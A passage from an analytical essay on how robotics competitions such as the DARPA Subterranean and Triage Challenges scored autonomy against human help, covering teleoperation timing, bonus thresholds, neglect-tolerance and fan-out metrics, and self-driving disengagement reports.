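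He was still overloaded. Each time he switched to another robot, he had to request its map or sensor data and wait, sometimes for several seconds, before he could give it a new goal. Between minutes 15 and 33, he scored no points. One reason was that a robot had sent him 30 reports of carbon dioxide within five minutes. The engineers had set its gas alarm to go off at half the concentration that DARPA had specified, hoping to detect leaks from farther away. He spent the last seven minutes deciding which detections to report, and sent no robot anywhere new.

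More robots can therefore mean more work for the operator, even if each needs little steering. CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, responded by building a software assistant for its supervisor. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes how this assistant used automated planning to help one person deploy and manage the robots.

### How often did CSIRO's supervisor step in?

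Kottege and colleagues published the share of the prize run that each of their four ground robots spent under different kinds of control. The table combines some of their categories:

| Robot | Steered, or sent to a chosen point | Carrying out a task the supervisor picked | Picking tasks in areas the supervisor prioritized | Picking tasks freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluey (legs) | 13.1% | 41.5% | 31.3% | 14.1% |
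| Bingo (legs) | 16.6% | 0% | 72.9% | 10.5% |
| Rat (tracks) | 30.0% | 4.1% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Bear (tracks) | 72.1% | 15.2% | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Operators rarely steered by joystick, doing so less than 2% of the time for the two robots with legs, 12.5% for Rat and 16.7% for Bear. But only Rat chose its own tasks most of the time. The other three mostly worked under some instruction about where to go or what to do first.

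These percentages do not show how many times the supervisor intervened or how long he was busy. He could mark an area as important in a few seconds, and the robot might then work under that instruction for 20 minutes. Bear's figure is high partly because it was the only working robot within radio range late in the run. The supervisor gave it all his attention and steered it by hand because that was faster. The CERBERUS figures are less useful here because they divide each robot's autonomous time into exploring, returning, repositioning and recovering, and leave out the supervisor's share.

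After DARPA canceled the cave event, CSIRO's team staged its own. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) analyzed the logs of four runs from that event and found that operators had hardly directed the robots, which suggested that the task might be possible without operators. They supervised the robots more actively at the later event in Louisville, perhaps because of the harder course, the prize money or the better tools for intervening.

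The team had changed its mind about those tools twice. In the Tunnel Circuit, its supervisor sent robots from point to point. In the Urban Circuit, he could only let them explore and couldn't influence where they went. For the Final Event, the engineers let him set priorities and override individual decisions, and they thought this had contributed a lot to the result. MARBLE, which came third, also changed its approach. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that the team had designed its system for very limited human input, until its supervisor noticed during the Tunnel Circuit that robots were reporting objects with the wrong type or location.

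More human control did not always help. At CSIRO's own cave event, its tracked robots rolled over several times, mostly when an operator took over and forced one into a place it would not enter on its own. Kottege and colleagues concluded that on such ground the robots' software drove better than a person with a delayed and incomplete view. The supervisor was more useful for choosing which passage to explore.

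The supervisor was also essential for the score, because a robot that can explore a cave without help can still depend on a person to recognize objects. During the prize run, CSIRO's robots sent him 203 reports of possible objects, of which only 29 were correct. If software had forwarded the first 45 to DARPA, and correct reports had been evenly spread among the false ones, about six would have been correct, compared with the 23 points the team scored. Engineers who expected to have no supervisor would have built a stricter filter, so the real loss would probably have been smaller.

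### What does a natural loss of contact test?

A planned blackout at the 2015 Finals ended within 30 seconds whatever the robot did, but a robot that lost its link underground could not get it back by waiting. It had to return to a place with a signal, or another robot had to come to it. Its software therefore needed rules for when to turn back and what to do if the way was blocked.

The supervisor also could not tell whether a robot was busy or had fallen. In CSIRO's first preliminary run, Bluey fell in the first ten minutes while crossing train tracks. The team found out only late in the run, when another robot came near enough to pick up its data. The next day, Bingo lost contact and slipped on the same tracks.

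For the prize run, the supervisor gave the area leading to the tracks a low priority, and Bluey did much better. It lost contact on its way to a subway platform and did not return until about halfway through the run. While out of contact, it climbed the stairs, explored the platform, went down the other side and left through the subway tunnel. On the way, it briefly came within range of Bingo, which had gone into the cave section, and carried part of Bingo's data back to the base station.

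This is better evidence of autonomy than anything from the 2015 Finals, because nobody could have steered Bluey up those stairs. But a person had kept Bluey away from the obstacle that had stopped the team's robots twice, and he knew about it only from the earlier runs.

A natural loss of contact is harder to compare between teams than a timed blackout. DARPA could give every robot at the Finals the same blackout schedule, but underground, the time without contact depended on a robot's route, its radio and where its teammates were. Two teams with 23 points may have worked without a link for very different lengths of time. Researchers can recover those times from logs, and CERBERUS published a timeline of when each robot was out of range, but the times are not part of the score.

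Two space contests used delays instead. In the SpaceBot Cup, held by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in 2013 and 2015, messages between a rover and its operators took about two seconds each way, and the operators could send commands only at certain times. No team completed the tasks in 2013. In 2015, NimbRo completed all the tasks with Momaro, the robot it had entered in the DARPA Finals, after making its software much more autonomous.

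NASA's Space Robotics Challenge took place in simulation. In the 2017 final, which Coordinated Robotics won, teams guided a humanoid through repairs at a Mars base over a low-bandwidth link with a delay of seconds, although a real signal to Mars takes minutes. A second round, which ended in 2021, moved to a simulated Moon and allowed no human input during a run. A delay makes steering difficult, but the operator still knows that a message will arrive, whereas a message to a robot in a cave may never get through.

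### Buying back the link

Teams underground could also avoid the problem by extending the link. The rules let robots leave equipment behind, and several teams used relay nodes, small radios that pass messages from one to the next. A node at a junction can carry a signal around a corner that would otherwise block it.

Two of the CERBERUS robots carried four nodes each. Each node weighed 245 grams and had its own battery. To drop one, the robot lowered its body and switched off an electromagnet. The node then slid to the ground and unfolded its antenna. The team also parked a wheeled robot where the three sections of the course met and connected it to the base station with up to 300 meters of optical fiber.

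The supervisor decided where to drop each node, and he used only three of the eight. Tranzatto and colleagues wrote that the robots had become reliable enough to work out of range and come back, and that the supervisor was too busy to think about where nodes should go. They thought more nodes would have brought in reports sooner, but only if software had placed them automatically. CSIRO had written such software but chose not to use it, because a badly placed node could block a narrow tunnel. Explorer's robots did drop their nodes automatically in the first two events, and they carried 24 in total.

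Coordinated Robotics took this approach furthest. The team had only four months to prepare for the Urban Circuit and gave its robots very little autonomy. According to Kottege and colleagues, its operator drove a robot into the course by video until the feed cut out, backed it up to where the signal was good, and parked it as a relay. Each parked robot let him drive the next one farther.

A relay therefore has the same effect on this kind of contest as good compression had in 2015, letting a team score where the organizers expected robots to be on their own. Relays are a sensible solution for a rescue crew, which needs the information and has no reason to care how autonomous the robots are. But a point scored over a chain of relays is weaker evidence of autonomy than a point scored when a robot brought the information back by itself, and DARPA counted them equally.

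Relays limited this strategy because they add weight, take time, and require someone to decide where to put them. By the Final Event, Coordinated Robotics' robots could also explore open areas by themselves, and the team scored two points. One team's result is not enough to show that relays are a poor substitute for autonomy, especially since this team was self-funded and most of its rivals had DARPA funding.

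### The contest without a supervisor

DARPA also ran the Subterranean Challenge in simulation, and this version did bar human input during runs. Teams submitted finished software, which DARPA ran on courses the teams had never seen. The software had to map, navigate and search "entirely autonomously", and DARPA refused to score any entry that needed an outside command. The robots still had to get their reports to a base station over simulated underground radio.

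It is tempting to subtract the virtual scores from the physical ones to find out what a supervisor was worth. Too many other things differed:

| | Physical Final Event | Virtual Final Event |
|---|---|---|
| Human input during a run | One supervisor | None |
| Robots | Built or adapted by the team | Chosen from a catalog, within a fixed budget |
| Objects on a course | 40 | 20 |
| Reports allowed | 45 | 25 |
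| Final score | Points from one run | Average over several courses, with repeated runs on each |

A team that found half the objects would score 20 points in the physical contest and 10 in the virtual one. Comparing percentages would remove that difference, but not the others. A simulated robot can get its foot stuck in a railway track only if someone has modeled both the foot and the track. A virtual team that did badly might have had weak software, a poor choice of robots or no good way to filter out false detections, a job CSIRO's supervisor did by hand.

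Comparisons within the virtual contest are more informative. All the teams had the same catalog and budget, and nobody could help during a run, so a higher score meant that a team's software and choice of robots had worked better. Repeated runs also reduced the effect of luck. The physical contest had a single deciding run, in which one more correct report from either leading team would have broken the tie.

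The virtual results show how well software could search simulated caves by itself, while the real robots in the physical competition had one person's help. To measure how much that person contributed, a team would have to run the same robots through the same course with and without a supervisor, enough times that a single fall on the train tracks would not decide the result.

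## Can a contest score autonomy directly?

In the physical Subterranean Challenge, a supervisor could help the robots for the whole hour without losing points. DARPA included some of that help in the scoring for the finals of its Triage Challenge, which ended on November 13, 2026. Officials timed how long team members spent at the controls, and a team could earn 15 extra points by staying off the controls for at least 60% of a run.

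Triage means sorting injured people by how urgently they need care. After an earthquake or an attack, casualties may far outnumber medics, who must quickly decide whom to treat first. In the contest's systems competition, drones and ground robots searched a staged disaster for actors and mannequins with simulated injuries. They reported each casualty's location and how severe the injuries were, without touching anyone.

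DARPA held events in Georgia in 2024 and 2025 before the 2026 finals in College Station, Texas. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a team's score for a run in 2025 was the number of injury details its robots identified correctly, minus penalties for wrong reports. Like the scoring in the 2015 Finals, this depended on results and did not show whether a person was steering the robots. DARPA added autonomy to the scoring for the 2026 finals.

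### Automatic triage, optional steering

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) for the Triage Challenge divided the work into triage and navigation. Software had to do all of the triage: notice a person, decide whether the person was hurt, assess the injuries and assign a category. An operator could not take a photo, mark a casualty in a picture, or confirm or reject the software's proposed category. The Subterranean Challenge had allowed this kind of help, and CSIRO's supervisor relied on it to reject false reports. In the Triage Challenge, no one checked the software's reports before it sent them, and false reports lowered the score on the courses that rewarded speed.

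Navigation covered planning a robot's path and pointing its sensors. People could do both by remote control, although they could lose the autonomy bonus for it. DARPA cared more about software that recognizes injuries than about better robots, so it had less reason to ban remote navigation.

All teams began on four courses called gates, each of which tested one part of the job:

| Gate | Task | What earned points |
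|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find casualties within 15 minutes | Correct locations, with more credit for early ones |
| 2 | Classify casualties at known positions within 5 minutes | Correct categories, with more credit for early ones |
| 3 | Assess injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation | The share of correct assessments |
| 4 | Measure heart and breathing rates from a distance | The share of readings within 5 heartbeats or 3 breaths per minute of the true value |

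At Gates 2, 3 and 4, a team without a suitable robot could carry its sensors through the course by hand, as long as software did the assessment. A system that could not move by itself could therefore score well at those gates.

DARPA enforced the ban on human triage by controlling what people could see and do, so officials did not have to examine every team's software. Only a designated supervisor could use the base station, the computer that sent the reports, and its display also appeared at DARPA's command post. At the gates, the supervisor worked in a tent away from the launch area. The supervisor and the people at the launch area could talk by radio about safety and equipment, but DARPA would disqualify a run if anyone used the radio to describe the course or the casualties.

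These measures could not fully separate triage from navigation. A pilot needs live video to steer a drone, and may notice a person lying behind a car. The rules kept the operator from marking the casualty in the picture, but not from flying closer and centering the camera on the person. The software would then detect a casualty that a human had already found.

### The operator clock

DARPA defined teleoperation in these rules as any human intervention with a controller, keyboard or mouse. To measure it, officials used marked zones around the equipment:

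1. Before the run, the team tells DARPA whether it intends to steer its robots or let them navigate by themselves.
2. The operators put their hand controllers on a table near the launch area. They may sit or stand beside the table, but touching it or anything on it counts as entering the zone.
3. A second zone extends four feet, or about 1.2 meters, around the supervisor's base station.
4. Time counts as teleoperation for as long as a team member is inside a zone. Each entry adds at least one second, however short it is.
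5. After the run, officials subtract the teleoperation time from the total time. The remainder counts as autonomous.

With this method, an official only has to see whether someone is at the controls, which avoids the arguments that would have come up in 2015 over whether a person or a robot had chosen a footstep. The method can overstate human help, because a supervisor who steps into the zone and does nothing still adds to the teleoperation time.

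The teleoperation clock can also miss a lot of help. A supervisor standing five feet from the screens could watch up to ten robots for half an hour, ready to step in, and the clock would record no teleoperation. If a robot got stuck, the supervisor could spend five minutes working out how to free it and then five seconds backing it away from a wall, and the clock would record only the five seconds. DARPA's old plan to count bits had the same weakness.

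Teams could also let their software use updates that medics on the course entered on their phones, far from the marked zones. A medic's correction could therefore improve the robots' information without adding to the teleoperation time.

DARPA also subtracted a single teleoperation time from the length of the run, regardless of how many robots the team had. Suppose a team with ten robots steers one of them for 12 minutes of a 30-minute run while the other nine work alone. People then control 12 of 300 robot-minutes, or 4%. If a team with two robots steers both for 12 minutes of a 30-minute run, people control 40% of the robots' time. Both teams would get an autonomy figure of 60%.

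### Three uses of the 60% threshold

At Gate 1, a team could win the $12,500 prize only if its robots navigated autonomously at least 60% of the time and found at least 60% of the casualties.

Teams also had to meet the same threshold to enter the human-machine lanes, where robots worked with medics and teams competed for the main prizes. To qualify, a team had to rank among the top four at the gates, have a working display for the medics, and show full autonomy for at least 60% of each run through Gates 1 to 3. A team that reached 60% in the lanes received the 15-point bonus.

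DARPA wrote on its website, in *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, that teams qualified by passing all four gates "at full autonomy". But the August rules let a person steer for up to 40% of each run, and the entry requirement did not cover Gate 4.

### How the human-machine lanes worked

A team could use up to ten robots and six people in a lane. The robots started ten minutes before the medics so that the medics would have casualty locations on their phones when they arrived. From that point, simulated casualties with life-threatening injuries died at preset times unless a medic reached them in time to treat them.

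DARPA combined five measures into a score of up to 100 points:

Score = 100 × (0.20 × T/N + 0.25 × A + 0.25 × B + 0.15 × P + 0.15 × E/H)

- **T/N** is the share of casualties treated in time. N is the number who would otherwise die before the end of the run, and T is the number of urgent casualties whom medics treated before they died.
- **A** measures how quickly and accurately the machines located casualties over 25 minutes.
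- **B** measures how quickly and accurately they made the first triage assessment over 15 minutes.
- **P** is the share of correct evacuation priorities, based on the casualties' condition in the last five minutes.
- **E/H** measures the choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles. H is the number of seats, between 4 and 12, and E is the number of correctly chosen casualties with the highest priority.

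To calculate A, DARPA checked the reports at five-second intervals. It took the number of casualties located so far, subtracted half a casualty for each false report, and divided the result by the total number of casualties. A is the average of these values over 300 intervals, with a minimum of zero. DARPA calculated B the same way over 180 intervals, but counted correct assessments instead of located casualties. Both leave out casualties who died during the run.

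This calculation makes early reports more valuable. In a run with 50 casualties, one located after 5 minutes counts for the remaining 20 of the 25 minutes. It adds 0.8 ÷ 50, or 1.6 percentage points, to A and 0.4 points to the final score. Locating the same casualty after 15 minutes adds 0.2 points to the final score. A false report after 5 minutes subtracts 0.2 points, as long as A stays above zero.

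The autonomy bonus came on top of the 100 points. The table shows how much a team would have to improve on any one measure to gain the same 15 points:

| Measure | Maximum points | Improvement worth 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 20 | 75 percentage points |
| Rapid location | 25 | 60 percentage points |
| Rapid triage | 25 | 60 percentage points |
| Evacuation priority | 15 | 100 percentage points |
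| Choice for the first vehicles | 15 | 100 percentage points |

For example, suppose eight casualties will die without treatment. One team's medics treat two of them, and its operators never touch the controls. Another team's medics treat all eight, but its operators steer for 13 minutes of a 30-minute run. If the teams do equally well on everything else, they tie, because the bonus is worth as much as treating six more casualties.

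DARPA's interest in systems that need little human intervention could justify a large bonus, because a robot that needs a pilot occupies someone when people are scarce. But the bonus did not depend on crew size, so a team could earn it with six people standing by.

The low weight for treatment may also be justified, because medics differ in skill and speed, and a larger weight would have made the result depend more on them. Still, the contest was meant to save more lives by helping medics, and the formula does not compare the number of people treated with the number the same medics could have treated without robots.

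### Why 60% and 100% earned the same

In a 30-minute run, a team could steer for 12 minutes and keep the whole bonus. One more second would cost it all 15 points. The table compares this rule with a bonus that falls in proportion to the teleoperation time:

| Time at the controls | Autonomy share | Bonus under DARPA's rules | Proportional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| 3 minutes | 90% | 15 | 13.5 |
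| 12 minutes | 60% | 15 | 9 |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 0 | 7.5 |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A team that could already manage 60% could not increase its bonus by making its robots more autonomous. It might still have gained on the other measures, for example because ten robots can search faster if they don't have to wait for a pilot. At the other end of the scale, a team that expected to need 20 minutes of steering had no reason to cut that to 15.

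Teams could also choose when to steer. Early reports earned more, so it made sense to use the 12 minutes of steering at the start. A run would still qualify as autonomous if operators steered for the ten minutes before the medics arrived and the two minutes afterward, which is 80% of the 15-minute period in which DARPA scored rapid triage.

After that, the robots could keep the bonus without doing anything useful. If the operators stepped back and every robot stood still for the remaining 18 minutes, the clock would record 18 minutes of autonomy. The team would still lose the points for any casualties it had not yet found.

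Runs with the same average can also differ in how often the robots needed help. One crew might step in for ten seconds every half minute, while another might steer for ten minutes and then leave the robots alone for twenty. Both runs would have an autonomy share of 67%, but the second is much better evidence of neglect tolerance, the length of time a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it.

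The threshold does have a safety advantage. Teams had to be able to take control in an emergency, and DARPA expected them to correct a robot that moved erratically or left the permitted area. With 12 minutes available, an operator could usually do this without worrying about the score. But a team that had already used 11 minutes and 55 seconds would have a strong reason to hesitate.

A proportional bonus would remove that sudden loss. Teams would lose half a point per minute of intervention, so a ten-second safety correction would lose them less than a tenth of a point. A minute of ordinary steering would lose a team slightly more than it could gain by locating one additional casualty after 5 minutes in the 50-casualty example. Operators would then have a reason to help only when they expected to gain more points than they lost.

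The rules treated other kinds of help very differently:

| Kind of help | Cost in the human-machine lanes |
|---|---|
| Recognizing or classifying a casualty for the software | Not allowed |
| Steering a robot | No effect on the bonus up to 40% of the run, then loss of all 15 points |
| Watching the robots | None |
| Repairs or a new battery in the launch zone | The time lost |
| Physical intervention on the course | Not allowed |

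The ban on physical intervention matches what Atkeson and colleagues recommended after the 2015 Finals. A robot that could not return to the launch zone had to stay where it was until the run ended.

DARPA also gave teams guidance for a complete loss of contact, which had caught some of them unprepared in 2015. Drones often fly back to their starting point when they lose contact, but inside a building they are likely to crash on the way. DARPA therefore told teams to make drones that entered buildings land where they were when contact was lost. Once a drone had landed, it could not take off again during that run. This was safer for the people inside, but even a short interruption could end a drone's search.

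### RoboScout wins the final

*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) described the final's scenario, in which a tornado had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped over in cars, and others lay on the ground or walked around asking for help.

RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize, and DART won $500,000 as runner-up, according to DARPA. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three Spots, which are four-legged Boston Dynamics robots. At an earlier event, the team had also tried its system in a separate scenario with U.S. Army medics.

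RoboScout had improved its position each year. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists it third in 2024 and second in 2025, with DART winning both times. The order could change a lot between scenarios. In 2025, DART scored 536 points in a simulated attack on a C-130 transport plane, far more than any other team, but only 192 in a night ambush, where it came fourth behind Coordinated Robotics, UAS-DTU and RoboScout. RoboScout scored 383 in the C-130 scenario and 247 in the ambush.

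DARPA chose the two finalists by adding each team's best day run and best night run in the semifinals, which gave some protection against a single bad run. But each team had only one run in the championship. RoboScout's victory is good evidence that its people and machines worked well together in that scenario, but weaker evidence that they would beat DART in most others.

The prize list does not show how autonomous the winning robots were. RoboScout would have received the same bonus whether its operators touched the controls for ten seconds or for almost 40% of the run. Both finalists had already shown they could reach the 60% autonomy threshold, because they had to meet it at the first three gates to enter the lanes. If both did so again in the championship, each gained 15 points and the bonus did not affect which of them won.

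Officials had to measure the autonomy shares anyway, and publishing them would make the result more informative. A table with each team's teleoperation time, number of entries into the marked zones and score before the bonus would show whether the robots that helped the medics most also needed the least steering.

### Credit for work done without a person

RoboCupRescue rewards autonomy differently, by giving extra points for hands-off crossings of a complex course. Here too, officials judge autonomy by watching the operator's hands, so they don't need to inspect the software, and a person can watch the robot closely without losing the extra points.

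In RoboCupRescue, a robot has to accomplish something to earn the extra points. A robot that stands still gets no credit for a crossing, whereas in the Triage Challenge its idle time would count toward the bonus. RoboCupRescue's method works well for a task with a clear start and finish. It is harder to apply to a search, where ten robots may look for dozens of people at once and an operator may steer one robot while another finds a casualty.

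DARPA could have combined the two methods using information it already collected. Its computers recorded when each casualty report arrived, and its officials timed the operators. If the officials also noted the time of each entry into a marked zone, DARPA could have counted the casualties that robots located after nobody had touched the controls for, say, two minutes.

Suppose two teams each locate 30 casualties in a 30-minute run and steer their robots only for the first 12 minutes. Team A finds all 30 during those 12 minutes. Team B spends that time getting its robots through rubble and into the buildings, and the robots find all 30 after minute 14 without further help. Both teams have an autonomy share of 60% and earn the bonus. Team A also scores higher for rapid location because it found its casualties earlier. A count of casualties located without recent operator input would be 0 for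 Team A and 30 for Team B.

Team B's operators would still deserve some credit, since they had brought the robots to places where there were people to find. The two-minute limit is also arbitrary, and a longer one would exclude more of the effects of earlier steering. But such a count would connect the robots' time alone to what they achieved in it, and would give teams that had already reached 60% a reason to keep improving.

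## What did the scores fail to measure?

None of the contests' scoring compared runs with more and less human oversight. Such a comparison would show a system's reliance on oversight, meaning how much worse or more dangerous its results become when people pay less attention, respond later or leave. In the Triage Challenge, a team that earned the autonomy bonus had left the controls alone for at least 60% of the run. No team repeated the run without touching the controls at all, so nobody knows how many casualties the bonus-winning robots would have found that way.

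### What a single score leaves out

A system's performance, such as the share of tasks it completes, depends on the quality of the communication link and the amount of human effort during the run. A contest score records performance at only one combination of the two, which results from the rules and the team's choices. Reliance on oversight is how much performance falls as the link gets worse or people help less, so measuring it requires results from at least two levels of link quality or human effort.

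Suppose two invented systems attempt the same tasks over a perfect link:

| | Full help | No help | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| System B | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

System A would win a contest with unlimited operator help, and system B would win if there were no operators. If performance changes linearly with the amount of help, the two systems tie at 72% when operators give 70% of full help, and B is better with any less. A power company with a trained crew on permanent standby should still buy A.

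The drop in performance when a robot loses human help can also be misleading by itself. A robot that completes 5% of its tasks with or without help does not rely on oversight, but it is useless. A fair comparison needs both the level of performance and the size of the drop.

Each contest covered only a small part of how performance depends on link quality and human help. At the 2015 Finals, link quality changed during the run, but so did the tasks, and teams could use unlimited human effort. The physical and virtual versions of the Subterranean Challenge allowed different amounts of help, but they also used different robots and courses.

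### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

In 2003, ten years before the Robotics Challenge Trials, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed neglect tolerance as a better measure of a robot's autonomy. To measure it, a researcher chooses a minimum acceptable level of performance and times how long the robot stays above it after its user turns to something else. For a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a rock, this neglect time is the time it takes to reach the rock.

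Olsen and Goodrich combined the neglect time, NT, with the interaction effort, IE, which is roughly the time a person needs to get the robot going again:

- Robot attention demand = IE / (IE + NT), the share of a person's time that one robot takes up.
- Free time = 1 − robot attention demand.
- Fan-out = 1 / robot attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE, an estimate of how many such robots one person can run.

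If a robot needs one minute of attention and then works unattended for nine, its neglect time is nine minutes. It takes up 10% of the operator's time, so one person could in theory run ten of them, which is a fan-out of ten. A robot that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out close to one.

In practice, one person can supervise fewer robots than the formula suggests. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in a study by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding simulated search robots leveled off at about eight, and that the limit probably depends heavily on the task. A later review in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) puts the figure at eight to twelve. The CERBERUS supervisor was overloaded with fewer robots than that, although each could work alone for minutes. Every time the supervisor switched to another robot, he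 or she had to request a map and wait for it. Olsen and Goodrich had already suggested that the effort of understanding a robot's situation after switching to it was probably the largest limit on fan-out.

Most interaction effort is mental, so nobody can time it by watching an operator's hands. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead calculated it by rearranging the fan-out formula: IE = NT / (fan-out − 1). Suppose a robot can work alone for nine minutes, but an operator can keep only four such robots busy. Each robot must then take about three minutes of attention at a time, even if the operator touches the controls for only ten seconds.

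A robot can raise its neglect tolerance just by driving more slowly, as Olsen and Goodrich themselves pointed out. At half speed, it takes twice as long to reach a rock, so its neglect time doubles even though the robot hasn't improved.

### An experiment that varied the help

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, came close to measuring how P changes with h. They had 40 students with no experience of the robots guide simulated ones through mazes. Each test session worked as follows:

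1. The student guides a robot for as long as he or she likes, then clicks a button to leave it.
2. The software picks a random time during which the student cannot return to that robot.
3. Meanwhile, the student guides a second robot or solves arithmetic problems.
4. The software records how fast the neglected robot gets closer to its goal, compared with the fastest possible progress.
5. When the time is up, the student can return to the robot, and the software records how long it takes to get back to its best performance.

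In 120 ten-minute sessions, the students steered the robot with a joystick, told it what to do at the next intersection, or gave it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots given a series of points still performed at about 40% of capacity, while robots under the other two methods had fallen to zero or nearly zero.

The researchers then tested the last two methods on a real robot in a condemned building. Eight students who had driven the robot before took part, and they played Tetris when they were not allowed to help it. The robot's peak performance was higher when it took instructions one intersection at a time than when it followed a series of points, but it also fell much faster once the student looked away. Systems A and B showed the same trade-off. The series of points had done better in the simulator, but the real robot often misjudged its own position and so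 misplaced the points.

A further test showed why results for one robot don't always carry over to a team. Crandall and colleagues used single-robot measurements to predict how quickly one person with three robots would reach nine goals. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much faster than predicted, because they parked the robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. People change how they work when they have too little attention for all their robots, so researchers have to test low levels of human help directly.

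### Counting help and rating difficulty

Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, identified the problem with contest scores in 2006, seven years before the Trials. They noted that competitions in a standard search-and-rescue arena counted victims found, minus penalties, without emphasizing whether the person or the robot had done the work. They collected measures that would help:

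| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Share of the mission completed with the intended level of autonomy |
| Intervention rate | Unplanned operator interventions per hour |
| Operator-to-robot time | Operator's working time divided by the robot's |
| Response time | Time from a problem or a request for help to the operator's intervention |
| Source of requests | Shares of requests for assistance made by the robot and by the operator |
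| Needless interruptions | Number of interruptions the operator rates as non-critical |

In their example, an operator who spends five minutes entering a plan that keeps a robot going for an hour has a ratio of 1 to 12. This measure would have distinguished the invented rubble crossings that earned the same score under the 2015 rules, because the operator in run A worked for half of the crossing and the operator in run B for 2.5% of it.

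The effectiveness measure is weaker because it depends on how much autonomy the designers intended. Steinfeld and colleagues rate a robot as 80% effective if it was meant to be fully autonomous but needs help 20% of the time. By the same rule, a robot designed for a person to steer constantly would be 100% effective.

A low intervention rate also means little if the task is easy. A working group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started from this problem. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), which presents the group's results, notes that a washing machine needs nobody during a wash, yet people do not consider it highly autonomous. The group therefore rated a system on mission complexity and environmental complexity as well as human independence.

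The ALFUS framework measures a robot's independence from humans by the ratio of human intervention time to mission time, the share of the plan that people prepared, the operator's workload, and the level of the operator's orders, from whole missions down to individual motors. The group that developed ALFUS proposed rating the environment by dividing the number of possible moves by the number of correct ones. The ratio is 1 in an open field, where every move is correct, and 20 on a rubble pile where only one of 20 possible footholds is safe. The group also wanted to rate how difficult the correct move was, because a narrow bridge is harder to cross than a wide one even if each offers only one way forward.

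Contests could have used ALFUS to distinguish an easy hands-off run from a hard one. But the ALFUS group left many of its scales unfinished, and its members had not settled whether the three ratings were independent. Contest organizers also need a single number to name a winner. The group considered averaging the ratings into one, but thought the result would probably be "over-simplified".

### Who was helping, and how hard were they working?

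The engineer who wrote a robot's software can achieve far more in ten minutes of helping it than a firefighter who first saw the robot that morning. In *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, Schneider and Wildermuth listed ease of use and reduced training as requirements for rescue robots, because the intended users are rescue teams. At the 2015 Finals, most teams had designed their displays for their own developers. Crandall and colleagues warned that neglect times apply only to the kind of operator tested, and advised testing people with the same skills as the real users.

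The scores also didn't measure how hard the operators were concentrating. One way to measure this is to give operators a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and count how much they complete. Olsen and Goodrich described an experiment in which drivers solved many more problems when the robot did more of the steering, even with very few participants. A contest could set operators a similar task while their robot turns a valve.

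DARPA would have had good reasons to refuse. An untrained operator could wreck a robot that a team had spent years building, and a team that drew a talented beginner would have an unfair advantage. These objections apply less to a small separate test than to the main run. Several first responders could each spend an hour learning the controls and then try to use the robot, attached to a safety line, to open the door.

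### Help before the run

The model's h counts only the help people give during a run, but they can do much of the work in the months before it. CHIMP's team completed 38 practice runs before the Finals, and the robot's score did not account for any of that effort. Olsen and Goodrich argued that reprogramming a robot to improve its performance is a form of interaction that takes tremendous effort. By their reasoning, a robot that works alone for an hour after weeks of adjustment has saved its makers little attention.

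Whether such preparation should count against a robot depends on how often people can reuse it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* shows that preparing a sequence for a new door can take an expert hours. Three hours of preparation saves only a minute if the robot opens the door once, but it comes to about 11 seconds per door if the same sequence works on 1,000 doors. A contest with one familiar door cannot show whether a sequence works only on that door or on most doors.

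A contest can test this by changing the task after the teams have finished preparing. The surprise task at the Finals did so on a small scale, and the Subterranean Challenge with whole courses. Organizers still have reasons to publish most tasks in advance. Teams need to know what strength and reach to build into a robot, and a rich team can guess at secret tasks by building more practice courses than a poor one. Spectators can also follow a race more easily when they know what each robot has to do. Organizers could keep most of these benefits by announcing the kinds of door and valve but not the exact models or positions.

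### Did the robot need the help?

An operator who takes over may be preventing a failure, saving a few seconds or just feeling nervous. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before a robot had detected any problem. Sometimes they were right, for example when a robot was driving quickly into a dead end. But people who distrusted a robot stepped in much sooner, so the same robot appeared less autonomous with a nervous user than with a confident one.

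Help can also hide a robot's ability, because the score then depends partly on the operator's habits. An experimenter could require operators to ask before intervening and refuse some requests at random. If the robot succeeds as often when help is refused as when it is granted, it did not need the help. Organizers can hardly refuse help when a 180-kilogram robot is about to fall down the stairs, but they could in a simulator or on a task where a mistake does little damage.

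California regulators counted takeovers of self-driving cars without knowing whether the cars had needed them. Until 2026, companies testing these cars on public roads had to report their miles and "disengagements" every year. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Critics thought this definition let companies withhold some events, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*.

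People nevertheless used the reports to compare companies. An invented example with two companies that each drive 100,000 miles on similar roads shows the danger:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to test drivers | Take over when in doubt | Wait as long as possible |
| Takeovers | 100 | 20 |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 5 | 15 |
| Miles per takeover | 1,000 | 5,000 |
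| Miles per necessary takeover | 20,000 | 6,667 |

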